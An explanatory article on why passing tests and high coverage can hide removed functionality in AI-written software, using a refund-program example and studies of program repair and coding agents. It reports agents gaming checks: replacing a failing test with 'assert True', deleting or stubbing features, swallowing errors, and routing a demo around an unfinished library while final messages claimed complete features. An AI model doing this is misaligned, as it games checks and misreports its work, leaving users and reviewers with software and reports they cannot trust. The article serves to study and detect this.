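# Why passing tests can hide missing functionality in AI-written software

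## What a passing test run establishes

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing what it does with what it should do. Programmers usually write these comparisons as small programs, so that a computer can repeat them all after every change. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code and run commands with limited supervision, run the same tests as they work. The person who receives the finished software may have little more than a passing run to judge it by. But tests check only the behaviour for which somebody wrote a comparison, so a program can lose a feature that its users need while every test still passes.

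### Tests, stand-ins and the agent's loop

A *test* calls part of a program with fixed inputs and either passes or fails. Most tests contain an *assertion*, a line that compares the actual result with the expected one and fails if they differ. For example, a test of an addition function might call it with 2 and 3 and assert that the answer is 5. A *test suite* is all the tests for a program. *Coverage* is the share of the program's lines, or of the branches at its yes-or-no decisions, that run during the tests. Code counts as covered even if no assertion checks what it did.

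A program's *specification* defines what it should do. It may be a written document, an interface contract that other software relies on, or an existing program that the new one has to reproduce. A *faithful implementation* does everything its specification requires, including the parts that no test covers.

Some components are awkward to run during a test. A test of a shop's software should not send email to real customers, so its author replaces the mail system with a *mock*, a stand-in object that exists only during the test. A *stub* is a placeholder that has a function's name and inputs but not its behaviour, though usage of the word varies. Meszaros (2007) classes the test stub as a stand-in that feeds chosen inputs to the code under test, and notes that some people use the term for a temporary implementation that serves until the real one is available. *XUnit patterns* (2007) reproduces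 Martin Fowler's definitions, which include only the stand-in sense. The temporary implementation matters more for missing functionality because, unlike a mock, it ships with the product if nobody replaces it.

A coding agent works in a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes how Codex, the company's coding agent, takes the user's request, calls tools, observes the results, updates the plan and returns an output. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* distinguishes the language model, which does the reasoning at each step, from the harness, a surrounding program that executes commands, collects their output and determines when the loop ends. In a typical coding task, the agent edits some files and runs the test suite. If any tests fail, the model receives the text of the failures and edits again.

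A test run detects only crashes and failed assertions. If the agent deletes a feature that no assertion checks, the next run returns nothing to repair. Anthropic's instructions to a long-running coding agent, quoted in ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, forbid removing or editing tests because "this could lead to missing or buggy functionality". That rule protects existing assertions but not behaviour that was never tested.

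### A refund program with five requirements

Consider a program that pays refunds for an online shop. It must (R1) deduct a 10% fee, (R2) refuse orders older than 30 days, (R3) cap the refund at the sum paid, (R4) write an entry in an audit log and (R5) email the customer. It has one helper function for each requirement and a main function that calls them in turn:

```python
def refund(order, requested):
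    check_age(order)                      # R2
    amount = cap(order, requested)        # R3
    amount = deduct_fee(amount)           # R1
    write_audit(order, amount)            # R4
    email_customer(order, amount)         # R5
    return amount

def check_age(order):
    if order.age_days > 30:
        raise RefundError("order too old")

def cap(order, requested):
    return min(requested, order.paid)

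def deduct_fee(amount):
    return amount * 0.9

def write_audit(order, amount):
    audit_log.append((order.id, amount))

def email_customer(order, amount):
    mailer.send(order.email, amount)
```

The cap comes before the fee, so a customer who paid 100 and asks for 150 receives 90.

The program has four tests, which use a mock in place of the mail system. The first requests a refund of 100 on a 5-day-old order for 100 and asserts that the function returns 90. The second requests a refund on a 45-day-old order and asserts that the program raises an error. The third requests a refund of 150 on a recent order for 100 and also asserts that the function returns 90. The fourth makes a valid call and passes if no error occurs. Together, the tests run every line. The table shows what would happen if each helper were still in place but had no effect.

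| Requirement | Helper | Test that would fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| R1, 10% fee | `deduct_fee` | The 5-day-old order returns 100, not 90 (the request for 150 fails too) |
| R2, 30-day limit | `check_age` | The 45-day-old order raises no error |
| R3, cap at sum paid | `cap` | The request for 150 returns 135, not 90 |
| R4, audit entry | `write_audit` | None |
| R5, email | `email_customer` | None |

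Suppose an agent replaces the bodies of `write_audit` and `email_customer` with `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. All four tests still pass. Customers receive the right sums, but the shop keeps no record of the payments and nobody gets an email. A test could have caught the missing email by asserting that the mock received exactly one message, but none of the four tests inspects the mock.

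The test that only looks for errors calls both helpers, so it appears to exercise them. Such tests are a normal part of real suites. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) note in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* that some test methods validate a program only by checking that it does not crash. An empty function cannot crash, so removing the code inside the helpers makes this test slightly more likely to pass.

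Let *S* be the behaviour that the specification requires, *A* the behaviour that at least one assertion checks, and *P* the behaviour that the program has. Undetected loss is the behaviour in *S* that is in neither *A* nor *P*. In the hollowed-out refund program, *S* contains R1 to R5, while *A* and *P* each contain only R1 to R3, so the undetected loss is R4 and R5. If the assertions are correct and all of them hold, everything in *A* is also in *P*, so any required behaviour that the program lacks is outside *A*. Any loss that remains after a passing run is therefore undetected. Some of it may be behaviour that nobody ever built. The rest is *removed functionality*, which is required behaviour that is missing because someone or something deleted it, stubbed it out or disconnected it without being asked to.

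The tests only partly check R1 to R3. A program that refuses orders older than 30 days and returns 90 for everything else would pass all four tests, yet it would pay 90 to a customer who had spent 20. The tests leave most cases of the fee and the cap unchecked. *The Specification Spectrum* makes the related point that when the developer and the language model both miss an edge case, the unit test passes and the production code stays broken.

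### Three claims of different strength

A passing test run establishes that every assertion held and no unexpected error occurred, on the inputs and in the environment tested. Coverage separately measures which code ran. Neither result shows that the program meets its specification, which is what matters to a user, but people can easily take "the tests pass" to mean that it does.

Passing tests, running all the code and meeting the specification are separate things, and none implies another. A test can pass without running the code it names if a mock has replaced that code. A suite can run every line and still fail. A program that meets its specification can fail a test if the test is wrong. For that reason, *Respect the Spec*, a page of advice on coding with language models, tells programmers to find out whether a failing test is right and not to delete it to get a pass.

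It is easy to treat a weaker claim as a stronger one in practice too. *Silent Success* (2026) collects nine cases in which a person or process did this, including a release gate that passed on checks it never ran. In seven of them, a single query, command or comparison would have caught the error. The cases are not a representative sample, so they don't show how common the mistake is, but they suggest that the missing check is often easy to run.

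### How deleting code raises coverage

Teams often set a minimum coverage figure in the hope of tying the first claim to the third. If a program has 100 lines and the tests run 80 of them, coverage is 80%. Writing tests that run the other 20 lines raises coverage to 100%, but so does deleting those lines. Either change would meet a 90% minimum, even though deleting the lines removes part of the program instead of testing it.

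If *C* of *N* lines run, deleting *d* lines that never ran raises coverage from *C/N* to *C/(N − d)*. Deleting *d* lines that did run lowers it to *(C − d)/(N − d)*, unless coverage was already 100%, in which case it stays there. The refund program starts at 100%, since all 12 lines inside its functions run. If the agent empties the two helpers, coverage is still 12 out of 12. If the agent instead removes the two calls from `refund` but keeps the helpers, 8 of 10 lines run and coverage drops to 80%, which might prompt someone to look. Deleting the two unused helpers then restores it to 100%.

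Deleting untested code can raise code coverage because coverage is measured as a share of the code that currently exists. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) proposes scoring tests against the task description, independently of the implementation, so that deleting code does not improve the score. For sets of three tests, going from no prompt coverage to full coverage modestly raised the chance of detecting a fault, by 7 percentage points with one scoring model and 9 with another. The effect disappeared for larger sets, whose detection rate was already high.

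### Coverage and fault detection

Coverage, though imperfect, might still be a good guide in practice if suites with high coverage tend to catch more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested this in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They took five open-source Java systems, the largest with 724,000 lines, and drew random subsets from each system's developer-written tests: 1,000 subsets of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, and so on up to 3,000 tests where a system had that many. This gave 31,000 suites. For faults they used mutants, which are copies of the program with one deliberate change each, and they counted how many each suite detected.

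Coverage and detection were strongly correlated when suite size was ignored. Kendall's τ, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was between 0.79 and 0.95 for the share of all mutants detected. But larger suites cover more code and detect more mutants, and comparing only suites of equal size always weakened the correlation. For Apache POI, a library for Microsoft documents, τ fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size. For Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to essentially zero.

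A second measure in the same study is more relevant to missing functionality. It counts only the mutants in lines that the suite ran, so it measures how well the tests check the code they reach. Among suites of equal size, its correlation with coverage was generally low. For the database HSQLDB, the correlation was −0.35 even without controlling for size, because the suites with higher coverage contained tests that ran a lot of code but detected few of the mutants in it. Stricter kinds of coverage did not help much either. The refund program illustrates this. Its only decision has a single condition and the tests cover both outcomes, so the suite scores 100% on line, branch and condition coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding under-tested code but unsuitable as a quality target.

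Other researchers dispute how much follows from this. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), a paper at the same conference, compared the suites of many different projects, because practitioners seldom choose between suites and usually evaluate the one they have. It found that line coverage predicted the detection of mutants best among the coverage types studied. The paper's lead author, Rahul Gopinath, and Reid Holmes of the rival paper later joined Chen and colleagues in a reassessment. They criticized fixing suite size, because developers do not aim for a number of tests and a random draw from a finished suite does not resemble how anyone builds one. Size and coverage are also so closely correlated that holding one constant necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection, so that weakening cannot show that size was the real cause.

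Their own experiment used 231 real faults from Java projects. When they added tests one at a time, choosing each because it raised coverage, the resulting sets detected faults more often than random sets of the same size. So coverage is better than chance for choosing which test to add next. But full coverage was still a poor reason to stop adding tests. When they reduced fault-detecting suites to smaller ones with the same coverage, the reduced suites lost a substantial part of their ability to detect faults.

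The relationship between coverage and detection may also be different at high coverage. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarises work by Chekam and colleagues, who found that detection increases significantly only when coverage reaches a high level. Inozemtseva and Holmes concede that their random suites rarely reached that level and that they could have missed such an effect.

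*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on tests written by language models. The study had 11 models, mostly from 2025, write over 100,000 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests reached higher branch coverage also caught more bugs (a correlation of 0.86 across models), and suite size explained little of this. The correlation was weak among suites from a single model. When the models worked from code that already contained the bug, it was weak in every comparison. A program that has lost its audit entry already contains a bug, so high coverage from tests written after the loss is weak evidence that they would catch it.

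All of this research measures how well coverage tracks faults that some existing test can catch, so it leaves out undetected losses. Inozemtseva and Holmes had no practical way to inspect every mutant that the developers' full suite missed, so they assumed that these mutants did not change the program's behaviour and excluded them, up to 35% of the total in one system. The four refund tests would get a perfect score under that rule, which would treat a mutant that drops the call to `write_audit` as harmless because it survives all four. The studies of real faults have a similar limit because they use bugs for which a developer had already written a failing test.

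### Removal on request

Deleting behaviour is often the right thing to do. Programs accumulate dead code, which nothing calls any more, and owners withdraw features. If the shop decides to stop emailing customers, R5 leaves the specification, and an agent that deletes `email_customer` has faithfully implemented what remains. Without that decision, the same edit counts as removed functionality. The code and test results are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing whether someone with authority over the specification asked for the behaviour to be removed.

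*Respect the Spec* argues that some parts of a system belong to the specification, and that changing them is occasionally correct but should not happen as a side effect of other work. In one of its examples, an Anthropic Sonnet model could not fix a failing test, so it replaced the test's contents with `assert True`, which always passes. In another, Sonnet 3.7 was asked to add type declarations to a file and renamed a key in a public function's output because the old name clashed with a reserved word of the language. The new name would have broken any outside program that read the old key. Nobody had asked for either change, but each removed an obstacle to the task.

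Requests to tidy up code are harder to judge, because "unused" can mean that nothing calls the code or only that no test runs it. The 20 unexecuted lines in the 100-line program could be leftovers that nothing calls, or they could handle a failed payment that no test simulates. Permission to remove dead code covers only the leftovers, but deleting the 20 lines raises coverage to 100% in either case.

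## How functionality disappears without a check failing

Agents can remove code even when nobody asks them to. They usually work towards some check, such as a failing test, a tool that enforces project rules, or an instruction to fix whatever is wrong. The check passes once the fault is gone, whether the agent corrected the faulty code or deleted it. Deleting it is often less work, because the agent only has to know where the code is and doesn't have to work out what it should do.

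Functionality can disappear when an agent deletes a feature that contains a defect, replaces a function with a stub, drops a side effect, or leaves a feature in place with nothing using it.

### Program repair by deletion

Researchers encountered the problem before language models wrote much code, in systems that repaired bugs by generating many candidate changes and accepting any that passed the tests. A well-known example, *GenProg* by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, evolves variants of a faulty program and relies on the existing tests "to encode both the defect and required functionality". The failing test represents the bug and the passing tests represent everything the program must continue to do, so a change can break required behaviour that no test checks and still be accepted.

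In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined patches that three patch generation systems, GenProg, AE and RSRepair, had produced for a benchmark of 105 defects in real programs. A *plausible patch* passes the available tests but may still be incorrect. Qi and colleagues required the right output for every test input, and only 110 of GenProg's 414 reported patches met that standard. Many of the others had been accepted because the test scripts checked only whether the program ended with exit code 0, the conventional signal of success. One patch that the scripts accepted for PHP, shown in the conference slides (Qi and colleagues, 2015), was `main(){ exit(0); }`, a program that does nothing except report success.

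| System | Defects attempted | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |

Most of the plausible patches had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`. Their code often looked more complicated, which made this hard to see.

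Qi and colleagues found a common pattern behind these patches. One test exposes a defect in a feature that no other test uses, and the patch makes the test pass by removing the feature. The same thing can happen in the refund program. Suppose that the real mail system raises an error when an order has no email address. A developer makes the mock do the same and adds a fifth test, which requests a refund of 100 on such an order and asserts that the function returns 90. The test fails. A proper repair would skip the email only when there is no address, but this change also works:

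```diff
     write_audit(order, amount)            # R4
-    email_customer(order, amount)         # R5
     return amount
-
-def email_customer(order, amount):
-    mailer.send(order.email, amount)
```

All five tests now pass and coverage is still 100%, but no customer gets an email. A reviewer who reads only the new test and its result would think the bug was fixed.

The real programs lost more important functionality. In libtiff, an image library, a test triggered a faulty check for integer overflow, and no test needed the check to work correctly. The patches removed the check, which restored an old security hole that let remote attackers run their own code. Patches for the compression tool gzip left it unable to decompress non-zero files.

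Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a repair system that can only remove functionality. For each suspicious statement, Kali tries forcing an `if` condition to be always true or always false, inserting a `return` before the statement, and deleting the statement. It accepts a patch if the program then produces the right output for every test input. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct ones for 3, doing at least as well as each of the more elaborate systems. It had at most 1,700 candidate patches per defect and usually found its patch within tens of minutes. If the tests had checked for the required functionality, a system that only removes functionality should rarely have passed them.

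Qi and colleagues concluded that a weak test suite may be good enough for human developers but not for automatic repair. Developers understand the application and want a correct fix, so they are unlikely to disable decompression just to make one test pass. GenProg was guided only by test results. Qi and colleagues expected deletion to succeed less often where tests cover the faulty feature better, and acknowledged that results might differ for other programs and test suites.

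Stronger tests eliminated GenProg's incorrect patches without leading it to correct ones. Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the incorrect patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new incorrect patches for two defects. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. GenProg may have failed because it could rarely construct the correct code. A later system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the defects, but only 3 of those patches were in GenProg's search space.

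Deletion is sometimes the right repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) found that Kali's patch for PHP's `substr_compare` function had the same effect as the developers' own fix, which removed an `if` statement. A reviewer therefore can't reject a patch just because it deletes code. But a deletion that turns a failing test into a passing one is a reason to look at the tests. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) used a Java version of Kali for this purpose, on the grounds that a successful repair by deletion often means no test specified what the deleted code should do.

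### Deleting a feature to satisfy a rule

Coding agents can write new code far more freely than GenProg could, so they have less need to delete code. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, November 2026) found that they often do so anyway. The study used 25 pull requests (proposed changes to a code base) in ten open-source projects, each adding a small feature. They contained 31 planted defects, most of which broke project rules that tests usually don't check, such as a ban on importing web code into the module that handles data. Another five pull requests had no defect.

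The agent was Claude Code, run with three Anthropic models: the small Haiku 4.5, the medium Sonnet 5.5 and the large Fable 5.1. Each model worked on each pull request five times, which gave 125 runs per model on the defective ones. Agents working alone were instructed to review the changes against the project's conventions, fix any problems the changes introduced and keep the edits minimal. An agent can literally satisfy those instructions by deleting a new file that breaks a rule.

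Haiku removed the feature in 13 runs, Sonnet in 31 and Fable in 44. Wynter counted a removal when the planted defects were gone but a non-test file that the pull request had added was missing or contained no code. For two pull requests whose feature was a renaming, undoing the renaming also counted. Fable removed the feature in 24 of its 45 runs on architectural rules and in 5 of 25 runs on the pull requests with no defect.

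These removals would distort any evaluation that checks only whether the defect is gone. By that measure, Fable succeeded in 80% of runs and Sonnet in 72%. When Wynter also required the feature's files to remain, Fable fell to 45% and Sonnet to 47%, putting Sonnet ahead.

Wynter then gave the agents findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker that reports where each violation is and what a repair should achieve. CodeAssure can also report that a file added by the pull request has disappeared, and Wynter ran the experiment with this deletion check on and off. The table gives the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the feature. The percentages are the share of runs that ended in a repair that compiled and kept the feature.

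| Model | Working alone | With checker, deletion check off | With checker, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 (26%) | 19 (54%) | 7 (69%) |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 (46%) | 29 (70%) | 2 (90%) |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 (45%) | 17 (85%) | 0 (93%) |

Telling the agents exactly what was wrong did not reliably stop them from deleting features. Without the deletion check, Sonnet removed almost as many features as when it worked alone, and Haiku removed more. Turning the check on reduced removals for all three models but barely changed how often the defect disappeared, so the agents were mostly repairing code that they would otherwise have deleted. GenProg, by contrast, usually found no better fix when stronger tests ruled out its deletions.

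The check's effect on the repair rate was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Fable, partly because nine of Fable's rewrites in one project did not compile. The check raised the average cost per change by 13% to 42%. In six of the nine runs that still ended in a removal, the checker reported the missing file but the agent did not restore it.

Wynter is affiliated with the company that develops and sells CodeAssure. To reduce bias, Wynter wrote the defects and a scoring specification for each before any agent ran, used a scorer that does not depend on the checker, and published the outcome of every run. But the rules about emptied files and undone renamings were added after a review of scored outcomes, and rescoring all the runs with them changed nine results from repairs to removals. The same team built the scorer and the checker, nobody audited the final changes blind,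 and outsiders can see the full records only under a confidentiality agreement. The comparison between runs with the deletion check on and off is less exposed to bias than the comparison with agents working alone, because agents had the same instructions and number of sessions whether the check was on or off.

The agents also had no tools for compiling code or running tests, and the scoring did not include the projects' tests. The results therefore show how agents satisfy an instruction or a rule checker, not how often they delete a feature to pass a test suite. The study covered only one agent and one family of models.

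### Models that delete too little

Language models sometimes delete too little code, although Wynter's results might suggest that they generally delete too much. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied patches by five leading models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues on which tests decide success. In an average task among the 197 in their analysis that all five models solved, the patches left in place about 28% to 35% of the code that the developers had deleted. In 29% of all passing patches, the model kept the logic that the developers had removed and added a condition to bypass it.

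The two studies are compatible because the tasks differ. Wynter's agents deleted features that a pull request had just added, while Ebrahimi and colleagues studied older code that developers had decided to remove. The tests were weak evidence here too. When Ebrahimi and colleagues gave 34 tasks to four newer models, 86 of 136 attempts passed the original tests, but only 57 also passed an added check that the obsolete code was gone. Some of the other 29 may still have been valid, since a program can behave correctly with the old code in place.

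Trimming a bloated patch can also remove code that it needs. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) tested ways of removing unneeded edits from 6,724 successful agent patches. When the procedure used only the projects' existing regression tests to decide what to remove, it removed 2,540 pieces of code that stricter checks showed were necessary. Those regression tests had passed before the patches, so they did not check the new fixes. With the stricter checks, the procedure could remove 2,717 unneeded pieces at once, and 99.8% of the patches still passed. An agent that trims its own patch and checks only that the old tests still pass could easily remove the functionality it was asked to add.

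### Stubs and functions emptied in place

A missing file is easy to notice, but a function can lose its behaviour and keep its name. Suppose an agent rewrites the refund program and, instead of working out the fee, writes this:

```python
def deduct_fee(amount):
    return 90
```

The original four tests all pass, as they would for any program that rejects old orders and pays 90 for everything else. The stub also discards the result of `cap`, so the program has lost both R1 and R3. The function still exists, `refund` still calls it, and coverage is still 100%. One visible sign of the loss is that the function no longer uses its input.

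A stub is an easy way to get a passing run because the rest of the program needs only something with the right name that accepts the right inputs. The tests require the right answer in only a few cases, so returning a constant may be enough. Kali's inserted `return` statements work the same way. In a function that returns an integer, Kali tries returning 0 and then −1, regardless of what the function is for.

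Wynter found similar cases among runs that the scorer had counted as repaired. The scorer looked for missing or emptied files, so Wynter also built the code and inspected the changes in all 851 runs, including some from a comparison with GitHub Copilot's code review. Four contained stubs, and in another 21, all in Python, the agent had kept the file but removed the behaviour that the pull request added. The planted defect in those 21 cases was a forbidden import into the part of the program that defines data formats. A validator, which checks incoming data, needed the import. Deleting the validator made the import unnecessary and satisfied the rule, but left the data unchecked.

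Eight of those 21 runs had the deletion check switched on. In a separate run that the scorer did count as a removal, Haiku emptied a file instead of deleting it, and the checker did not report this either. Wynter recommends extending the deletion check to functions and validators. That would catch missing validators but not the fee stub, because the `deduct_fee` function still exists.

### Lost side effects

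A *side effect* is anything a function does apart from returning a value, such as writing to a file or sending a message. Tests can miss side effects because the simplest assertion checks only the returned value. Checking a side effect takes an extra step, such as reading an audit log after a refund.

Error handling can hide this kind of loss. Suppose the shop moves its audit log to a database that the test environment can't reach. Three of the original four tests now crash in `write_audit`. The fourth still passes because the program refuses the 45-day-old order before it reaches the log. An agent could provide a test database, or it could do this:

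```python
def write_audit(order, amount):
    try:
        audit_log.append((order.id, amount))
    except Exception:
        pass
```

The new code catches and ignores every error, so all four tests pass. The function still writes the entry when the database is available. But the original program stopped with an error if it could not write the entry, whereas the new one completes the refund without a record. If someone enters the wrong database password in production, the shop will lose every audit entry and nothing will report a failure.

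Catching the error is tempting because a crash is one of the few things a test run can detect. Adding the catch takes a few lines, requires no knowledge of the database and can look like careful programming. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite a GitClear analysis of 623 million code changes, in which constructs that mask errors rose by 47%. That figure does not measure how many of them hid the loss of required behaviour.

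Some side effects are harder to see because they matter only over time. Qi and colleagues found patches that fixed memory errors by removing the code that releases memory after use. The patched programs passed the tests but could gradually run out of memory. This can be a reasonable compromise, since the program may never run long enough to fail, and human developers sometimes do the same. But short tests would not reveal that anyone had made it.

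### Features that are present but unused

An agent can also write the required code and never connect it to the part of the program that the tests run. Suppose the shop wants to use its refund code on several websites and asks for a reusable library, with a demonstration page for trying it out. The original four tests now work through the page:

```python
# refunds.py: the library the shop asked for
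def refund(order, requested):
    ...                       # full implementation, never called

# demo.py: the page the tests use
def handle_request(order, requested):
    if order.age_days > 30:
        raise RefundError("order too old")
    return min(requested, order.paid) * 0.9
```

The tests pass because the page contains its own copy of the rules they check, so they would pass even if `refund` were empty. Each failing test concerns something the page does, so editing the page is the most direct way to make it pass. Making the page use the library takes more work and doesn't make any more tests pass.

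In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) observed this in a larger task. They asked agents to recreate a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's library of interface components. The original program, which used the React web framework, served as the specification. The new version had to be a reusable library for another framework, Angular. Every run used the same task description, which asked for "standalone, reusable building blocks" and explicitly ruled out monolithic demos.

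The study used GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model attempted the task three times in each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In one condition, the agents had no access to the 222 tests the researchers used for scoring. In the other two, they could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. These two conditions differed only in whether the instructions included a warning that the tests were a development aid and not the goal.

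The tests operated the table in a browser, so they needed a demo application to run against. A high score could therefore come from the library or from code written directly into the demo. Ma and colleagues checked whether the demo used the library for four parts of the table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column of the results table shows the number of parts for which the demo bypassed the library, out of 24 in each condition.

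| Access to the tests | Claude scores | GPT scores | Parts that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 24 |
| Access, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221, 222, 161 | 6 of 24 |
| Access, without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 222, 221, 221 | 14 of 24 |

Without the tests, the agents built real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. With access to the tests, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222. In the other run, GPT never ran the tests. But in seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the demo bypassed the library for at least one part. GPT did this in all five runs where it used the tests, and Claude in two of six.

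Eight of the 20 bypassed parts had no working implementation in the library, so a developer who installed it would not get those features. One GPT run delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library, although the agent's final message listed sorting, selection and resizing as implemented. For the other 12 parts, the library contained an implementation that the demo never called.

Ma and colleagues used a *no-op ablation* to confirm that the 12 implementations were unused. They replaced the relevant library code with code that does nothing and reran the tests for that part. A GPT run and a Claude run had both scored 222 overall and passed all 29 column-resizing tests. When they emptied the resizing code in each library, the GPT run still passed all 29 tests, but the Claude run failed 12. Every test still passed for all 12 implementations that the audit had classed as unused, while some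 tests failed for each of the three controls it had classed as used.

An unchanged score shows that the tests never depended on the library code. The unused GPT implementation might still work for someone who installs the library, but the 222 passing tests are no evidence that it does.

The study has only three runs for each combination of model and condition, all on one component, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often agents do this elsewhere. Ma and colleagues leave that question open and argue that a controlled case can show that a mechanism exists without a large sample. The ablation supports this argument because it changes the delivered code directly and does not depend on comparing groups of runs.

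The comparison between conditions is weaker because access to the tests was not the only difference. Agents with access also received a browsable set of examples from the original table. Agents without access delivered no demo, so the researchers wrote one for each of their libraries for scoring. Those demos called the library by design, so the zero in the table's first row partly reflects the set-up. The two sets of instructions also differed in more than the warning.

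Ma and colleagues say the agents were not cheating. The agents could not read the test code, a correct library would have passed every test, and the instructions never made the score the goal. They contrast this with *reward hacking*, in which a system exploits a flaw in the measure of success. On their account, the tests were accurate but incomplete, and the agents passed them to the detriment of the library.

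That distinction reasonably describes the tests, but it does not settle whether the agents' behaviour was a failure of integrity or of competence, a question Ma and colleagues consider later in the paper. One GPT agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests that it was deliberately working to the tests. The final messages described complete libraries that did not exist, which could mean that the agents had not noticed the gap. The answer affects what might prevent the problem, since a clearer instruction should help an agent that has misunderstood the task. The evidence on that is mixed. With the warning, all three Claude runs kept the demo connected to the library, but both GPT runs that used the tests bypassed the library for three of the four parts.

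## Listing the behaviour that must survive

A reviewer can recognise a missing feature only by comparing the program with some record of what it should do. A test suite is an incomplete record, and a general request for a reusable library doesn't specify the parts it needs. A *behaviour list* is a more specific record that pairs each behaviour that must survive a change with the assertion that would fail if that behaviour were missing.

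### Where the items come from

Whoever makes the list can start with the written requirements, manuals and help pages, but also has to go through the old program, because users depend on behaviour that nobody documented. The program's public functions, command-line options and configuration settings show what users can ask for and what happens when they leave a setting at its default. Its error handling shows which requests it refuses and how. Finding side effects requires a separate search for code that writes files, changes stored data or contacts other systems.

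Each item should be a single statement that someone can check. "Each paid refund adds one audit entry with the order number and the amount after the fee" can be tested, while "The program records refunds properly" is too vague. An item that covered both the audit entry and a refund email could look satisfied when only one of them worked.

For the refund program, the list might look like this:

| Source | Item | Assertion that would fail without it |
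|---|---|---|
| Requirements (R1) | The program deducts a 10% fee | The 5-day-old order returns 90 |
| Requirements (R2) | The program refuses orders older than 30 days | The 45-day-old order raises an error |
| Requirements (R3) | The program caps the refund at the sum paid, then deducts the fee | The request for 150 returns 90 |
| Requirements (R4) | Each paid refund adds one audit entry with the order number and the amount after the fee | None |
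| Requirements (R5) | Each paid refund sends the customer one email with that amount | None |
| Old code: boundary | The program accepts an order that is exactly 30 days old | None |
| Old code: error case | A refused refund adds no audit entry and sends no email | None |
| Old code: order of steps | If the email fails, the audit entry is already in the log | None |

Three of the five requirements have an assertion. The last three items aren't in any document, and some may not matter to the shop. Its owner can strike those out, but an agent shouldn't make that decision by accident while rearranging the code.

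*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests finding gaps in a specification by checking whether it describes each tool call, interaction with an outside interface and error condition in the code. Here, checking the call to `mailer.send` would reveal R5 even if nobody had written it down. The paper also advises treating undescribed behaviour as deliberately undefined. That is reasonable for a new program, but an agent that applied this advice to an existing one could delete the audit log because nobody had documented it.

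### Linking items to assertions

Each item needs a link to an assertion, not just to a test. The refund program's crash-only test runs `write_audit`, so a table that matched requirements to tests could show R4 as tested. Whoever makes the link should be able to name the value that would be wrong if the behaviour disappeared. For R4, that could be the number of log entries after a refund. To confirm the link, someone has to remove the behaviour and see the test fail.

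Leaving an item out of the list does more harm than wording it badly. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri (2026) had language models write tests and repair code, and varied whether the test writer received the specification as a checklist of rules. For each of three Claude models, the process with the checklist produced correct code 38 percentage points more often than a strong baseline without it.

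In the experiment summarised in *Specification Grounding and the +38-Point Test Gap* (2026), tests written from the checklist detected all 30 bugs, and tests written from the same rules in a paragraph detected 27. When the researchers dropped the validation rules from the specification, the tests detected only 6. The remaining tests were still accurate, so a developer who saw only their results would have had no sign that rules were missing.

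### Three meanings of specification diffing

*Specification diffing* has no settled meaning. It can refer to comparing two versions of a written specification or interface description, comparing a specification recovered from the old code with one recovered from the new, or checking code against a specification item by item. The table shows what each procedure would find after an agent empties `write_audit`, assuming no mistakes in carrying it out.

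| Procedure | R4 is in the document | R4 was never in the document | The agent also deletes R4 from the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the document's old and new versions | Misses the loss | Misses the loss | Catches the loss |
| Compare specifications recovered from the old and new code | Catches the loss | Catches the loss | Catches the loss |
| Check the new code against the document | Catches the loss | Misses the loss | Catches the loss only with the old document |

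### Comparing two versions of a document

To compare two versions of a specification, the reviewer first gives each requirement an identifier that stays the same when the wording changes. The reviewer then pairs old and new requirements by identifier, pairs any leftovers by meaning, and classifies each old requirement as unchanged, altered or missing. For each alteration or loss, the reviewer looks for a decision that explains it. A line-by-line comparison is less useful because a rewritten document may differ in every line.

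Suppose an agent condenses the refund specification to "The program pays refunds on recent orders, up to the sum paid and less a 10% fee, and emails the customer." The sentence omits R4 and the 30-day limit in R2, though it sounds complete.

The same procedure works for an interface description, which lists a program's functions with their inputs, results and errors. Software can do much of the comparison. But `refund` takes the same inputs and returns the same sum whether or not it writes an audit entry, so comparing interfaces would not reveal the loss of R4 or R5.

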